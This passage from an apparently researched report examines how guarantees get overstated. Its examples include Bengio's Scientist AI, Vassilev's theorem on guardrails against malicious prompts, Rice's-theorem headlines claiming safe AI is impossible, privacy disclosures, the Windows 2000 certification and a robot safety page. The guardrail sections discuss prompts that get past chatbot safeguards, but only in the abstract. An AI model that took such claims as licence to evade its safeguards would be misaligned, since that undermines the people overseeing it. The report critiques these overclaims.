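In November, Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reported that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. Yet the article, an excerpt from a book about Canadian ideas, describes Scientist AI in the present tense as having "no goals of its own" and "no instinct to survive". It doesn't mention the theorem, so readers can't learn from it that the absence of goals is a design aim supported by a conditional argument. The article ends with the hope of showing that "AI can be put under human control".

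Bengio was more cautious in CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*. He described the alignment problem (making AI do what people want) as one he is still trying to solve. He said that even a solution would not stop people from using powerful AI against each other, and the paper also excludes such misuse. He added that LawZero had shifted its research towards goals that could have an effect sooner. The published interview doesn't mention the theorem.

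In the interview, Bengio compared today's AI to drivers who slow down only near speed detectors, and a more honest AI to a driver who believes God is always watching. The analogy could mislead people about the design, because that driver still wants to arrive early and behaves well out of fear, while the Predictor in the paper is supposed to have no goals at all.

### Vassilev's theorem about guardrails

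In *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025), Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at NIST, uses a version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem to conclude that rules can't make a chatbot refuse every forbidden request. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that a consistent finite set of mathematical rules can't prove every mathematical truth. *IEEE Security & Privacy*, a peer-reviewed magazine, published Vassilev's article in May 2026.

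Vassilev describes a guardrail as a checker that accepts a statement only if it is true and comes with a proof that the checker can verify. He then proves that for every checker there is a true statement about forbidden prompts that it can never verify. The statement in his proof is this one:

> Every program that outputs the prompt *x* is longer than *n*.

A short program can output a million copies of the letter A, but a long text without any pattern needs a long program. Suppose a checker could verify, for some forbidden prompt, that every program that outputs it is longer than a billion bits. A search program could then go through all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs until it found such a prompt, and output it. The search program might need 10,000 bits, plus about 30 to write down the number one billion, so a program of roughly 10,030 bits would output a prompt that supposedly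 requires more than a billion. This is a contradiction, so the checker can never verify this for any forbidden prompt, although it is true of infinitely many.

Vassilev concludes that some malicious prompts will get past any policy. This doesn't follow, because a guardrail only has to determine whether a prompt is forbidden, not how long a program must be to output it. Suppose a company forbids every prompt that contains the word "weather". There are infinitely many such prompts, so the theorem applies, and there are some truths about program lengths that the checker can't establish. But a one-line program that looks for the word still blocks every forbidden prompt.

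He adds a second theorem for real chatbots, which limit prompt length. Its proof allows for a case in which the statement about program length is false for every forbidden prompt. In that case, there is no unprovable truth, yet he counts the theorem as satisfied.

Vassilev's practical conclusion may well be right. Real policies prohibit meanings rather than particular words, and he points out that people can express the same request in endless ambiguous ways. Attackers also keep finding prompts that work. These observations are good evidence about today's chatbots, but they come from experience, not from the theorem.

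### "AI guardrails will always fail"

In its press release, NIST repeats the inference that unprovable statements imply successful attacks. It writes that there will always be a way to make an AI disregard its rules, and that "it's just a matter of finding it". Journalists did not introduce this error, just as they did not introduce the gap in Mobileye's formula.

NIST is more careful about the consequences, explaining that the proof does not give attackers a method and that companies can still make attacks much harder. Vassilev recommends searching constantly for new weaknesses, updating the guardrails and preparing to limit the damage when an attack succeeds, which is sensible whether or not the theorem supports it.

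Help Net Security's headline, *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt*, accurately summarises what NIST claimed. It omits the word "finite", but that hardly matters because every real set of rules is finite. CADE's headline, *NIST study questions limits of fixed AI safety guardrails*, is milder, and the word "fixed" points readers towards NIST's advice to keep updating guardrails.

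CovertSwarm, a security vendor, made the boldest claim in a post titled *AI guardrails will always fail. NIST just proved it mathematically*. The post quotes Vassilev's statement that no finite set of guardrails is "universally robust against adversarial prompts". A guardrail can fall short of that standard and still stop 999,999 out of a million malicious prompts, so the statement doesn't support the title's claim that guardrails always fail.

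### What Rice's theorem rules out

The October headlines relied on a result that the mathematician Henry Rice proved in 1953. He showed that no single program can always tell correctly whether another program's behaviour has a given property, such as "never deletes a file". This holds for any such property that some programs have and others lack.

*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) illustrates the difficulty with a program that searches the even numbers above 2 for one that is not the sum of two primes. If it finds one, it opens a safe. The safe stays closed forever only if no such number exists, which mathematicians believe but have not proved. A universal checker would have to settle this question and every other one that could be built into a program. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can always predict whether another will ever stop, which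 rules out such a checker.

Rice's theorem rules out a single method that works for all programs, but it allows proofs about particular programs. For example, it is easy to prove that a program will never open a safe if all it does is print "good morning" and stop. The seL4 developers proved that their kernel follows its specification. Rice's theorem didn't prevent this because they designed the kernel and wrote the proof for it specifically.

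Tegmark and Omohundro's plan to block every program without a proof also avoids the problem. It would block some harmless programs, probably including the one about even numbers, but nobody would have to judge every program in existence. Pérez-Acle proves a version of this, showing that a gatekeeper can't have a checkable list of exactly the safe programs, but under suitable conditions it can have one that contains everything it must allow and nothing it must refuse. He also ran simulations with 2.2 million random programs and found that the obstacle comes from programs designed to cause trouble, not typical ones.

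Other researchers also separate the general case from the particular one, though not always in their titles. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, state in their abstract that no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary AI is aligned. They add that engineers can build provably aligned AIs from provably aligned parts. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026), despite its much more sweeping title, states that any specific, fixed finite system can in principle be checked, and that only a check covering all finite systems at once is impossible.

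Rice's theorem doesn't contradict the Scientist AI theorem either, because Bengio and colleagues try to limit how often training produces a dangerous Predictor. They don't claim to have a program that can recognise every dangerous Predictor.

### "Scientists proved the impossibility of safe AI"

In October 2026, RBC-Ukraine published *8 квадриллионов лет на проверку*, whose headline translates as "8 quadrillion years to check: scientists proved the impossibility of safe AI". On 4 October, another Ukrainian site published *Невозможность создания абсолютно безопасного ИИ доказана математически* ("The impossibility of creating absolutely safe AI is mathematically proved"). Both headlines confuse being safe with being provably safe. Rice's theorem is about checking programs, and an AI can be safe even if nobody can prove it.

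Both articles cite a "study" in the *Transactions of the American Mathematical Society* without giving an author, a title or a date. Rice published his theorem in that journal in 1953, so the study is probably his paper. The passages about AI alignment and a quantum algorithm from 1996 must come from somewhere else. Someone who saw the word "study" in October 2026 would naturally assume the discovery was new.

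RBC-Ukraine describes Rice's theorem fairly well, as showing that no program can automatically check arbitrary code. It then claims that nobody can therefore guarantee that an AI will behave safely in every situation, and that scientists have given up trying to prove safety mathematically. But LawZero had published its theorem three months earlier.

The same outlet had made a similar leap in September, when RBC-Ukraine's *Межа суперінтелекту* went from "no universal algorithm" to the claim that nobody can create an AI that fully checks another AI. *Sounding the Alarm on AI Alignment*, an opinion piece in OpEdNews, makes the leap within a single sentence. It says that Turing's result can be turned into "a proof that alignment is impossible", then gives an argument that shows only that nobody can predict misalignment "in general".

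The "8 quadrillion years" in RBC-Ukraine's headline is the time a computer would need to find the shortest route through 30 cities by trying every order, and has nothing to do with AI. The article then warns that six safety settings with ten options each give a million combinations. Its figures for the cities imply a computer that checks about a billion routes a second. At that speed, checking a million combinations would take a thousandth of a second. Real safety tests take longer than adding up distances, but the example hardly shows that checking is impossible.

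Mathematicians also don't have to try every route to prove that one is the shortest. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* describes such a proof for a route through 24,978 places in Sweden. In 2003, Keld Helsgaun found a route 855,597 units long. Over the next fourteen months, researchers raised the proven minimum length of any route until it matched Helsgaun's, so no shorter route could exist. The calculation took the equivalent of about 85 years on a single computer.

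## What experiments show about readers and stated conditions

Checking which conditions a headline leaves out is easier than finding out what its readers then believe. Researchers have run experiments on what readers believe about differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee about personal data that Apple, Google and the US Census Bureau have used. The guarantee's strength depends on a number called epsilon, which organisations often mention only in technical documents.

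### What epsilon allows

Suppose a company asks every member of a team whether their manager supports them, and tells the manager how many said no. A manager who knows that everyone else said yes can work out the last person's answer from the count. To prevent this, the company can add random noise to the count before reporting it, so a true count of 1 might appear as 0.3 or 1.8.

A method $M$ is $\varepsilon$-differentially private if, for any two databases $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one person's record, and for any set $S$ of possible results,

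$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S].$$

One person's data can therefore change the probability of any result by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, as *Differential Privacy* (2014) explains. By Bayes' rule, the report can multiply the manager's odds that this person said no by at most that factor. The table shows how certain the manager could become.

| Epsilon | Largest change in the odds | If the manager starts at 50% | If the manager starts at 1% |
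|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 times | 52.5% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 2.7 times | 73% | 2.7% |
| 8 | 2,981 times | 99.97% | 97% |

With an epsilon of 8, a manager with a faint suspicion could become almost certain, and the company could still truthfully say that it uses differential privacy. Epsilon sets an upper limit, so the manager may learn much less. But the epsilons of reports about the same people add up, so eight reports with an epsilon of 1 each have a combined limit of 8.

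The guarantee also depends on where the noise is added. In the "central" version, the company stores everyone's real answers and adds noise only to what it publishes. A hacker who breaks into the database gets the real answers, and the theorem still holds because it covers only the published results. In the "local" version, each person's phone or computer adds noise before sending the answer, so the company never has the real answers.

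### The values Apple did not publish

In June 2016, Apple announced that it would use the local version of differential privacy to learn things such as which emoji people type. It named the method and the types of data but not the value of epsilon. Tang, Korolova and colleagues reverse-engineered the software to find it in *Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12* (2017).

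Each item a Mac sent had an epsilon of 1 or 2, within the range researchers usually recommend. But the software let a Mac send several items a day.

| Type of data | Epsilon per item | Items allowed per day | Daily limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| New words | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Emoji | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Links into apps | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Search hints | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | | | 16 |

In practice, a Mac could reach only 6 a day because it did not yet send data about links, while an iPhone could reach 14. Apple renewed the allowance every day and let unused amounts carry over, so the total had no fixed limit. At 16 a day, it would reach 480 after a month.

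These totals describe the worst case, in which somebody links all of one person's items, although Apple sent the items without names or device identifiers. They don't mean that Apple could read what people typed. Tang and colleagues praise the local design and don't settle how much omitting the identifiers helps. But they object that users could not make an informed choice without the numbers, and that Apple could change them without telling anyone. In a test version of the next iPhone software, the daily limit had already risen by at least 29.

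Apple's announcement was true, but it left out epsilon, the quantity that determines how strong the guarantee is. This omission is closest to dropping a probability. Experts interviewed for *We Need a Standard* (2025) agreed that epsilon should be among the key facts on a privacy label, and other researchers have proposed a public register of the epsilon values that organisations use.

### What people expect from the usual descriptions

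Cummings, Kaptchuk and Redmiles (2021) collected 76 descriptions of differential privacy from companies, news outlets and academic papers for *I need a better description*. Most did not specify whether the system was central or local. The researchers condensed the 76 into six short ones, each typical of one theme, such as the technique or the companies that use it.

They then surveyed 1,208 Americans online. Each person imagined being asked for their salary or medical records for a good cause. Six groups each read one of the descriptions of privacy protection, and a seventh read none. Everyone then judged whether statements such as "a criminal who hacks the organisation could learn my medical history" were true.

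People who read that those who join a dataset "incur almost no risk" had 2.6 times the odds of believing their data were safe from hackers, compared with people who read no description. Calling the method the "gold standard" or mentioning that Apple and Uber use it nearly doubled the odds, although neither description contains any information about hacking. The belief is correct for a typical local system but wrong for a typical central one, and readers could not tell from the description which kind they were dealing with.

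Cummings and colleagues compared six descriptions on six dangers without adjusting for the number of comparisons, so some of the weaker results may be due to chance. The effect of "almost no risk" on beliefs about hackers is one of the strongest results. Overall, people were right about fewer than half of the dangers when the system was local and about half when it was central.

The descriptions stated no conditions for these people to overlook, so they assumed the protection they expected such a technology to give. A hospital manager who reads that an encryption library is "formally verified" may likewise assume that the proofs cover all of it.

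People do care about such details when they get them. In a separate survey of 1,216 people, about half wanted to know about the risk of hacking before sharing anything. Of these, those told there was no such risk had about three times the odds of sharing their data as those told the risk was high. Yet none of the six descriptions in the other survey made people more willing to share. Cummings and colleagues suggest that each description probably addressed dangers that many of its readers were not worried about.

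Results from Germany partly conflict with those of the American survey. Kühtreiber, Pak and Reinhardt (2022), in *Replication*, repeated parts of a 2020 study by Xiong and colleagues, whose participants were mostly in the United States and India. They ran two experiments, averaging 728 people each, with samples chosen to represent the German population. Participants who read about differential privacy were more willing to share data with a health app than those who read nothing about it. The results may differ from the American survey's because Kühtreiber and colleagues used the descriptions that had worked best in the 2020 study, rather than typical ones from companies and newspapers.

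Comprehension was low in the German results, as in the earlier ones. People offered the local version, which was safer, did not share more than people offered the central one. The most persuasive description stated a consequence, that the data stay protected even if somebody breaks into the company's database.

### Explaining the number

*What Are the Chances?* (Nanayakkara, Smart and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people can understand epsilon itself. Researchers asked 963 Americans to imagine that they wanted to give their manager a bad review but feared revenge. In this scenario, the manager would see only a noisy total but already knew that everyone else had answered yes.

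If the employee stays out of the survey, the true number of "no" answers is 0. If the employee takes part, it is 1. The manager's best guess is that the employee said no whenever the reported number is above one half. With the kind of noise used in the study, the chance that the manager guesses wrong is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}e^{-\varepsilon/2}.$$

With an epsilon of 0.5, an employee who doesn't take part will be suspected in 39 out of 100 possible reports, and one who does will be suspected in 61. With an epsilon of 4, the numbers are 7 and 93. The researchers could use these numbers to explain the guarantee without mentioning epsilon.

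Some participants read these odds as text, and others also saw them as a chart with 100 small icons. A third group got five examples of the number the manager might see for each choice. One comparison group read an ordinary description without epsilon, and another read a version of the story with no privacy protection.

The researchers measured understanding by asking whether the manager was more likely to suspect people who took part, and whether this was more than twice as likely. Compared with people who saw the examples, those who read the odds as text had 4.7 times the odds of a better score, and those who saw the chart had 7.6 times the odds. People who were good with numbers also scored higher, so even the better formats may be harder for others to understand.

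Being told the odds also affected whether people would share their answer. Each increase of 1 in epsilon reduced the odds of sharing by about a fifth, as expected if people noticed that the protection was weaker. Still, with epsilons between 0.1 and 4, people who were told the odds were more willing to share than people who got the ordinary description.

The group given the examples understood the risk worst but was the most willing to share, with nearly four times the odds of the group that read the ordinary description. A company that tested its disclosures only on whether they persuaded people to share would have chosen the one that people understood least.

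People's impressions were a weaker guide to which explanation worked. Nanayakkara and colleagues found that people who read the odds, with or without the chart, felt more confident that they understood the protection than people who saw the examples. But this difference was much smaller than the difference in scores, and no format made people feel they understood the protection better than the ordinary description did.

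### Consequences before mechanisms

The experiment with the odds covered epsilon but not the choice between central and local differential privacy. *Models Matter* (Smart, Nanayakkara and colleagues, 2024) focused on that choice. Its label, designed for a medical charity, lists five ways someone might learn a patient's history, such as a hack, a court order or a published chart, and shows whether differential privacy prevents each one. The central version protects only against disclosure through the chart.

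Researchers refined a label in interviews, then compared it with other explanations in a survey of 698 people. They found labels about consequences promising, but explanations of how the method works were not enough to give people accurate expectations. Adding a short account of the method to a label about consequences increased people's trust.

For the warehouse robot, this suggests that "may hit people who run" would be a more useful warning to a manager than "assumes bounded human velocity". Both express the same condition, but only the first includes what happens when the condition isn't met.

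### How exaggeration reaches the news

Most people learn about research from journalists, who often work from press releases. *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* notes that reporters under time pressure often use these releases without enough checking, and that the releases rarely contain caveats. LawZero's release about Scientist AI was unusually good by that standard because it included a warning near the end.

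*The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) examined where exaggeration enters health news. It compared 462 press releases on health research, issued by 20 leading British universities in 2011, with the original papers and with 668 news stories. The comparison could show whether an exaggeration in a news story was already in the university's press release.

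Exaggeration in health news was strongly associated with similar exaggeration in the press release, according to the summary by Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2019) in *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases*. They looked at three types: advice that goes beyond the research, claims that one thing causes another, and conclusions about humans from studies that were not about humans. The last resembles widened scope, since a result about mice is presented as a result about people.

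The earlier study also found that exaggerated press releases did not appear to attract more news coverage. If so, universities gain little coverage by overstating their results. The comparison is observational, however, and press officers and journalists may independently make the same exaggeration on some topics.

The NIST and Amazon cases fit this pattern, because the reporters mostly repeated mistakes already in the announcements. The Mobileye case fits less well, because one website claimed far more in its headline than Intel did in its release.

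Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2020), in *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news*, report that causal overstatements in health press releases became less common after researchers drew attention to them. The timing alone doesn't prove that the research caused the change.

### A fixed table for medicines

Patients face a similar problem when they read about a drug. Lisa Schwartz and Steven Woloshin developed the Drug Facts Box, a one-page table that lists a drug's benefits and harms side by side, with numbers for each. The box for the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab shows that the two main trials, taken together, found no meaningful advantage over a placebo in memory, reasoning or daily functioning. It also shows how often serious harms occurred, including swelling and bleeding in the brain.

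*Navigating the Prescription Drug Information System* reports that, in randomised trials, people who received the drug facts box understood the drugs better and made better-informed choices than people who received the standard information. Woloshin co-wrote that paper, but other researchers have also tested such boxes. *Alternative package leaflets improve people's understanding of drug side effects* describes a randomised survey that compared standard leaflets with drug facts boxes and one other format. A standard leaflet may list headaches as a side effect without showing how many people would have had a headache anyway.

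It is less certain that the table itself makes the difference. *Risk communication in tables versus text* points out that most earlier studies did not compare the box with text that had the same content. One used a long, confusing official leaflet that gave different information about benefits and harms. People may have done better with the box only because it told them something the leaflet didn't. Cryspen's product page left out which parts of libcrux were verified, and a plain sentence with that information might have helped as much as a well-designed table.

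### From privacy and medicine to proofs about software

None of these experiments was about verified software or provably safe AI. A closer parallel is the lock icon that Chrome used to show beside web addresses. The icon meant that the connection was secure, but Smart and colleagues note that some people took it to mean that the website was safe. A fraudulent shop can have a secure connection. Chrome moved away from the icon because of concerns that people trusted it too much. In this report's terms, these users widened the claim's scope from the connection to the website and swapped the property "secure" for "safe", although the icon was accurate in its original sense.

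When a guarantee's conditions are left out, people assume it gives whatever protection they hope for. This finding is the most likely to carry over to other guarantees, since it appears with both differential privacy and the lock and doesn't depend on any particular mathematics. An engineer who buys encryption software knows more than the people in these surveys, but Draper's hackers found that even engineers who worked with verification tools overestimated what the proofs covered.

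There is less reason to expect odds to work as well for proofs about machines or AI as they did for epsilon. Nanayakkara and colleagues could calculate their figures because the company chooses the noise. Nobody can calculate in the same way how often a warehouse floor will be wet, and for Scientist AI the two numbers in the theorem are unknown. A chart of 100 icons would have to show a guess, or an upper bound too high to give people much information.

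The drug trials have a similar limit. A facts box reports what happened to patients who took the drug, including those who did badly. A proof doesn't cover what happens when its assumptions fail, so a table about the proof would have to get this from tests or accident records.

The people in the privacy surveys were also making a hypothetical decision about their own data, with the explanation in front of them. An official who approves a robot makes a real decision for other people, may have weeks to make it, and can ask the manufacturer questions, which should make stated conditions easier to notice. But the official may see only a summary that somebody else wrote.

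Researchers could directly test how readers interpret claims about proofs. *Claims of causality in health news* (Adams, Challenger and colleagues, 2019) is one model for such a test. The trial divided 312 press releases from nine press offices into four groups. One had headlines and main claims that matched the strength of the evidence, another had an explicit statement about whether the research could show cause and effect, a third had both changes, and a fourth served as a control. This design let the researchers separate the effect of an accurate headline from that of an added caveat.

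Researchers could write three versions of the release about the warehouse robot. In the first, they would call the robot "provably safe" without the three assumptions. In the second, they would add the assumptions at the end, and in the third, they would put them in the headline. They would then ask warehouse managers whether the robot might hit someone who is running, and whether they would let it work during a shift change, when people hurry to the door.

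## Disclosure formats for regulators and the public

Engineers and security agencies already have several ways to write down a guarantee's conditions. One of the best established comes from the Common Criteria, a scheme for evaluating product security.

### The Windows 2000 certificate

Under the Common Criteria, a vendor writes a Security Target, which lists the threats the product should counter, the security functions that counter them, and the assumptions about the environment. The vendor may also adopt a Protection Profile, a ready-made set of requirements for one type of product. A laboratory then checks the product and assigns an Evaluation Assurance Level (EAL) from 1 to 7.

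An evaluation assurance level (EAL) measures how thoroughly the laboratory checked a product against its requirements, not how demanding those requirements were. Shapiro's *Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation* gives the example of a customer who needs a program that paints the screen black. A program that very reliably paints it red could still get EAL4.

In October 2002, Microsoft's Windows 2000 received an EAL4 rating for meeting the Controlled Access Protection Profile. The official summary, NIAP's *Validation Report Microsoft Corporation Windows 2000* (2002), has a short section on assumptions. The table gives the main ones, each with an invented example of how an ordinary office might break it.

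| Assumption | How an office might break it |
|---|---|
| All the information on the system is equally sensitive | Salary records are on the same server as the lunch menu |
| Administrators are competent and not malicious | The part-time administrator never removes old accounts |
| The whole network is under one management, with one set of rules | Someone connects the office to the internet |
| Only authorised people can reach the machines | A visitor sits down at an empty desk |

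According to Shapiro, the profile specifies protection suitable for "an assumed non-hostile and well-managed user community" and excludes determined, well-funded attackers. But NIAP, the US body that oversaw the evaluation, wrote that users might try to get around the controls. Even a buyer who read both documents might not know whether to plan for such users.

Microsoft (2002) said the certificate covered the "broadest set of real-world scenarios" of any operating system. The announcement gives the level but omits the profile and its assumptions. Its subheading, which jim (2002) reproduced on a cryptography mailing list, was "Achieves Highest Level of Security Evaluation". Commercial laboratories in the US scheme could award only levels 1 to 4, so "highest" was true in that sense, but most readers would not have known that the scale went up to 7.

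Administrators got better information from Microsoft's *Administering Windows 2000 Security*, which said that the Security Target set out usage assumptions, mostly taken from the profile. The Register (2002) pointed its readers to the assumptions and remarked that certificates lose value "as soon as the real world starts creeping in". The assumptions were therefore public, but buyers who saw only "EAL4" had no reason to look for them.

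Shapiro, who was developing a competing operating system, understated what the evaluation covered. He wrote that under EAL4 "essentially none of the code is inspected". But the official description of the level, which jim's message reproduces, includes analysis of part of the program and an independent search for weaknesses. NIAP also reports that the laboratory ran Microsoft's automated tests on five configurations and added its own tests. Jarvis (2004), in *On Shapiro's Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation*, complained about how often people cited Shapiro's essay, but agreed that people often overstate what a level implies about security.

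Shapiro's best suggestion was to write "CAPP/EAL4", adding five characters so that the profile's abbreviation always appears with the level. Microsoft later had reason to want something similar. In *The importance of Evaluated Configuration*, a Microsoft employee objected that Windows and a rival system from SuSE both had "EAL4+", although the Windows evaluation covered more of what the system could do.

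### Safety cases as diagrams

The Security Target lists assumptions but doesn't necessarily show which conclusions depend on which assumptions. Goal Structuring Notation, developed at the University of York in the 1990s, shows these dependencies in safety cases by drawing the cases as diagrams. Claims go in rectangles, evidence in circles, and assumptions in ovals marked with an A. Boxes with rounded ends hold the context, such as the site and the type of load.

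For the warehouse robot, the top rectangle might contain "The robot is acceptably safe in warehouse 3". Below it, one branch would deal with collisions and another with falling boxes. The oval for "the floor is dry" would be attached to the collision branch, so if the roof started to leak, an inspector could trace which claims depended on a dry floor. The branch about falling boxes would have no proof under it, making it clear that the proof about collisions covers only part of the argument.

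However, people can draw or write a safety case without looking hard for hazards. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, reported in 2009 that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors and had left about 40% of the identified hazards open. Many of those involved had assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years, and an oval for assumptions would have helped only if somebody had thought to record that one.

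### Proof assistants that print axioms

Some proof software can produce part of the disclosure automatically. In Lean, the command `#print axioms` followed by a theorem's name lists every axiom the theorem depends on. Rocq, formerly called Coq, has a similar command, `Print Assumptions`. For ordinary mathematics, Lean typically lists up to three standard axioms that most mathematicians accept. If the proof has a gap marked with the placeholder `sorry`, the list also includes `sorryAx`.

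This is more reliable than the libcrux status file, in which somebody wrote "yes" beside a proof that nobody had run. But people can easily misunderstand what the list covers. Suppose the robot's engineers enter "the floor is dry" as an axiom. Lean will then print it. More likely, they will write it as a condition inside the theorem:

> If the floor is dry, the sensors detect everyone within 5 metres and nobody runs, then the probability of a hit is at most one in a million.

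Lean treats this whole sentence as the theorem, so the list contains only mathematical axioms and nothing about floors. A manager who saw the list without the theorem might conclude that the proof assumes nothing about the warehouse. The manager also can't tell from the list that the engineers defined "hit" as contact with the front bumper, or that the kernel has a bug.

### A public register for epsilon

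The formats so far describe one product at a time. *Differential Privacy in Practice* (Dwork, Kohli and Mulligan, 2019) proposed a public register for comparing many products. In 2016 the team interviewed 11 people at the seven organisations they knew to be using differential privacy, and found no agreement on how to choose epsilon. One organisation allowed a total of 0.1 and called this arbitrary, while another was considering values of 1, 2 and 4 over a year.

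In the proposed "Epsilon Registry", organisations would disclose epsilon along with how information could leak, how fast the privacy loss adds up, when they stop using the data, and why they made these choices. The unit of protection is one of the most important entries. A film service might advertise an epsilon of 0.1 per film. For somebody who watches 200 films, the limits add up to 20, so the odds of a conclusion about that person's viewing habits could change by a factor of up to about 485 million.

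Dwork and colleagues expected few companies to volunteer these details and argued for a law requiring them. The register now exists but is voluntary. *A Community-Driven Differential Privacy Deployment Registry* (Altman, Ayalde and colleagues, 2025), a NIST draft, divides entries into three tiers. Entries in Tiers 2 and 3 include epsilon, but only Tier 3 entries include who is trusted with the raw data and which figures the organisation publishes without noise. A Tier 2 entry could therefore show a small epsilon without disclosing that the organisation also publishes a table of exact numbers alongside the protected ones.

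Under the draft, the editors may label an entry "Verified" once two reviewers have compared it with the organisation's own documents or interviewed a representative. The editors do not inspect anyone's code. The review helps catch copying errors, but people who have read about verified software could easily think the label means someone checked the system itself. "Matches published sources" would be more accurate.

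Nanayakkara, Ghazi and Vadhan (2025), in *Practitioners' Perspectives on a Differential Privacy Deployment Registry*, tested a prototype registry of 21 real systems with 16 practitioners. They told participants that the tiers measured openness, not quality, but several still rated systems more highly when more information about them was available. One took empty columns as a possible sign of lower quality, and another assumed that a missing detail meant a worse decision. Members of the public in the earlier surveys had instead filled gaps with the protection they hoped for. The sample was small and included only experts, but the result suggests that one advantage of a standard form is that readers notice a blank field much more easily than a fact missing from a brochure.

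The same study found reasons companies might not take part. Participants worried that critics or regulators would use an entry against the organisation, and one said that colleagues would see it "as a liability rather than a potential positive". Two also feared that newcomers would copy popular settings whether or not they were good.

By July 2026 the register was online, and OpenDP, the Harvard-based project that hosts it, still described it as mainly for practitioners. A regulator can look up a system there but will need an expert to interpret the entry.

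### NIST's questions for buyers

*Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025), published as NIST Special Publication 800-226, helps buyers question vendors' claims about differential privacy. It gives the example of a vendor who promises that it will be "impossible to re-identify an individual" in a database. Differential privacy limits how much a published result can reveal, so "impossible" presents a probabilistic guarantee as an absolute one.

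The guidelines arrange the questions in a pyramid, with epsilon and the unit of protection at the top and matters such as who can access the raw data at the bottom. Each layer depends on those below it, since even a very small epsilon won't protect the raw data from theft.

NIST says the guidelines are meant for policy makers, among others. They are final but advisory, so vendors don't have to answer the questions, and those who do need not use a common form.

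### One page for the warehouse robot

A buyer or safety inspector needs something shorter than a Security Target and easier to read than a theorem. The page below is for the invented warehouse robot. It resembles the seL4 developers' list of assumptions, but also includes the evidence for each assumption and who is responsible for it.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Property proved | If all four assumptions below hold, the robot hits a person with probability at most one in a million per shift |
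| Part covered | The program that plans routes and decides when to brake |
| Parts trusted without proof | Cameras, brakes, processor |
| Harms not covered | Falling boxes, toppled shelves, blocked fire exits, accidents with other vehicles |
| Limit on the risk when shifts with failed assumptions are included | About 3% per shift; the true risk may be far lower |
| Date and version | 1 October 2026, program version 4.2; the build system ran the full proof that day and found no gaps |
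| Needs renewal after | Any change to the program, cameras, brakes, maximum load or floor |

| Assumption | Evidence | Who monitors it | What happens if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| The floor is dry | Wet on 10 of the last 1,000 shifts | Cleaning crew | The robot may slide into someone; the crew parks it until the floor dries |
| Nobody runs | Reports of runners on 6 of the last 1,000 shifts | Shift supervisor | The robot may not stop in time; the supervisor parks it at shift changes |
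| The sensors detect everyone within 5 metres | Dirty or faulty camera on 4 of the last 1,000 shifts | Automatic test every hour | The robot may not brake at all; a failed test parks it |
| The brakes stop a full load within 2 seconds and 1 metre, and fail on at most one shift in a million | Manufacturer's estimate; no failures in 30,000 shifts | Mechanic, every month | The robot may not stop; the mechanic takes it out of service |

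The original statement of the guarantee listed only three assumptions. The fourth, the chance of brake failure, was in the world model, and the guarantee's figure of one in a million came from it. The engineers would probably notice this when they had to name their evidence. With no failures in 30,000 shifts, they can be 95% confident only that the brakes fail on fewer than about one shift in 10,000. The figure on the first line therefore depends on a manufacturer's estimate of a failure rate a hundred times lower than the tests can confirm.

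The 3% limit comes from the other three rows. If no two problems fell on the same shift, an assumption failed on 20 of 1,000 shifts, or 2%. A long-run rate of nearly 3% could also have produced that count, so the page gives 3%. Even brakes that failed on one shift in 10,000 would add only 0.01 percentage points.

The row on runners has the weakest evidence, because supervisors report only the runners they see. An inspector could ask the company to count them on camera footage for a week, which would take little work. An inspector who had read only "one in a million" would not know to ask for this.

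The software that runs the proofs should produce the build system entry directly, which fits Kobeissi's recommendation that developers run proofs automatically after every change. Nanayakkara and colleagues propose something similar for privacy software, which could save its settings in a file ready for the register.

### One sentence for everyone else

Most people will never see that page. A brochure or news report could use this sentence:

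> If the floor is dry, the cameras and brakes work and nobody runs, this robot will almost certainly not hit anyone; otherwise it might.

The sentence leaves out the numbers, the version and the evidence, but it has to keep every element in the table. Omitting any of them produces one of the four misstatements from the beginning of the report.

| What must stay | What a careless editor might write | Result |
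|---|---|---|
| The conditions | "This robot will almost certainly not hit anyone" | Dropped assumption |
| "This robot" | "Our warehouse vehicles" | Widened scope |
| "Not hit anyone" | "Be safe" | Swapped property |
| "Almost certainly" | "Never" | Dropped probability |

Conditions are also less likely to be cut if they come first. Electronic Design shortened Intel's sentence about self-driving cars by cutting the last few words, which contained the limit. Here the conditions come first, so an editor who cuts from the end removes only "otherwise it might". Those words are still worth keeping, because the privacy experiments suggest that people understand a consequence better than a technical condition.

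Workers on the warehouse floor need a different warning, such as "Don't run. The robot may not stop in time." It omits the proof but tells workers about the one assumption they can control.

### Objections to the page

The robot has four assumptions, but a large system could have hundreds, and few buyers will read them all. Putting the assumptions that fail most often first would help, as would the short sentence for people who will read nothing else. The full list doesn't need many readers, because one inspector, insurer or journalist who finds a false entry can warn everyone else, as The Register tried to do with Windows 2000. This works only if the list is public and somebody has a reason to check it.

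Unnoticed assumptions are a harder problem because nobody can list them. The 3% limit covers only the four assumptions on the page. If an unlisted problem, such as a reflective jacket that confuses the cameras, affects another 1% of shifts, the limit should be 4%. An outside checklist can catch some omissions, as IEEE 2846 does for assumptions about other road users. The company should also publish every collision and near miss. If the robot hits someone on a shift when all four assumptions held, the list is probably incomplete, and the company has to investigate and issue a new page. That correction comes too late for the first person hit, so the page should not be the only protection.

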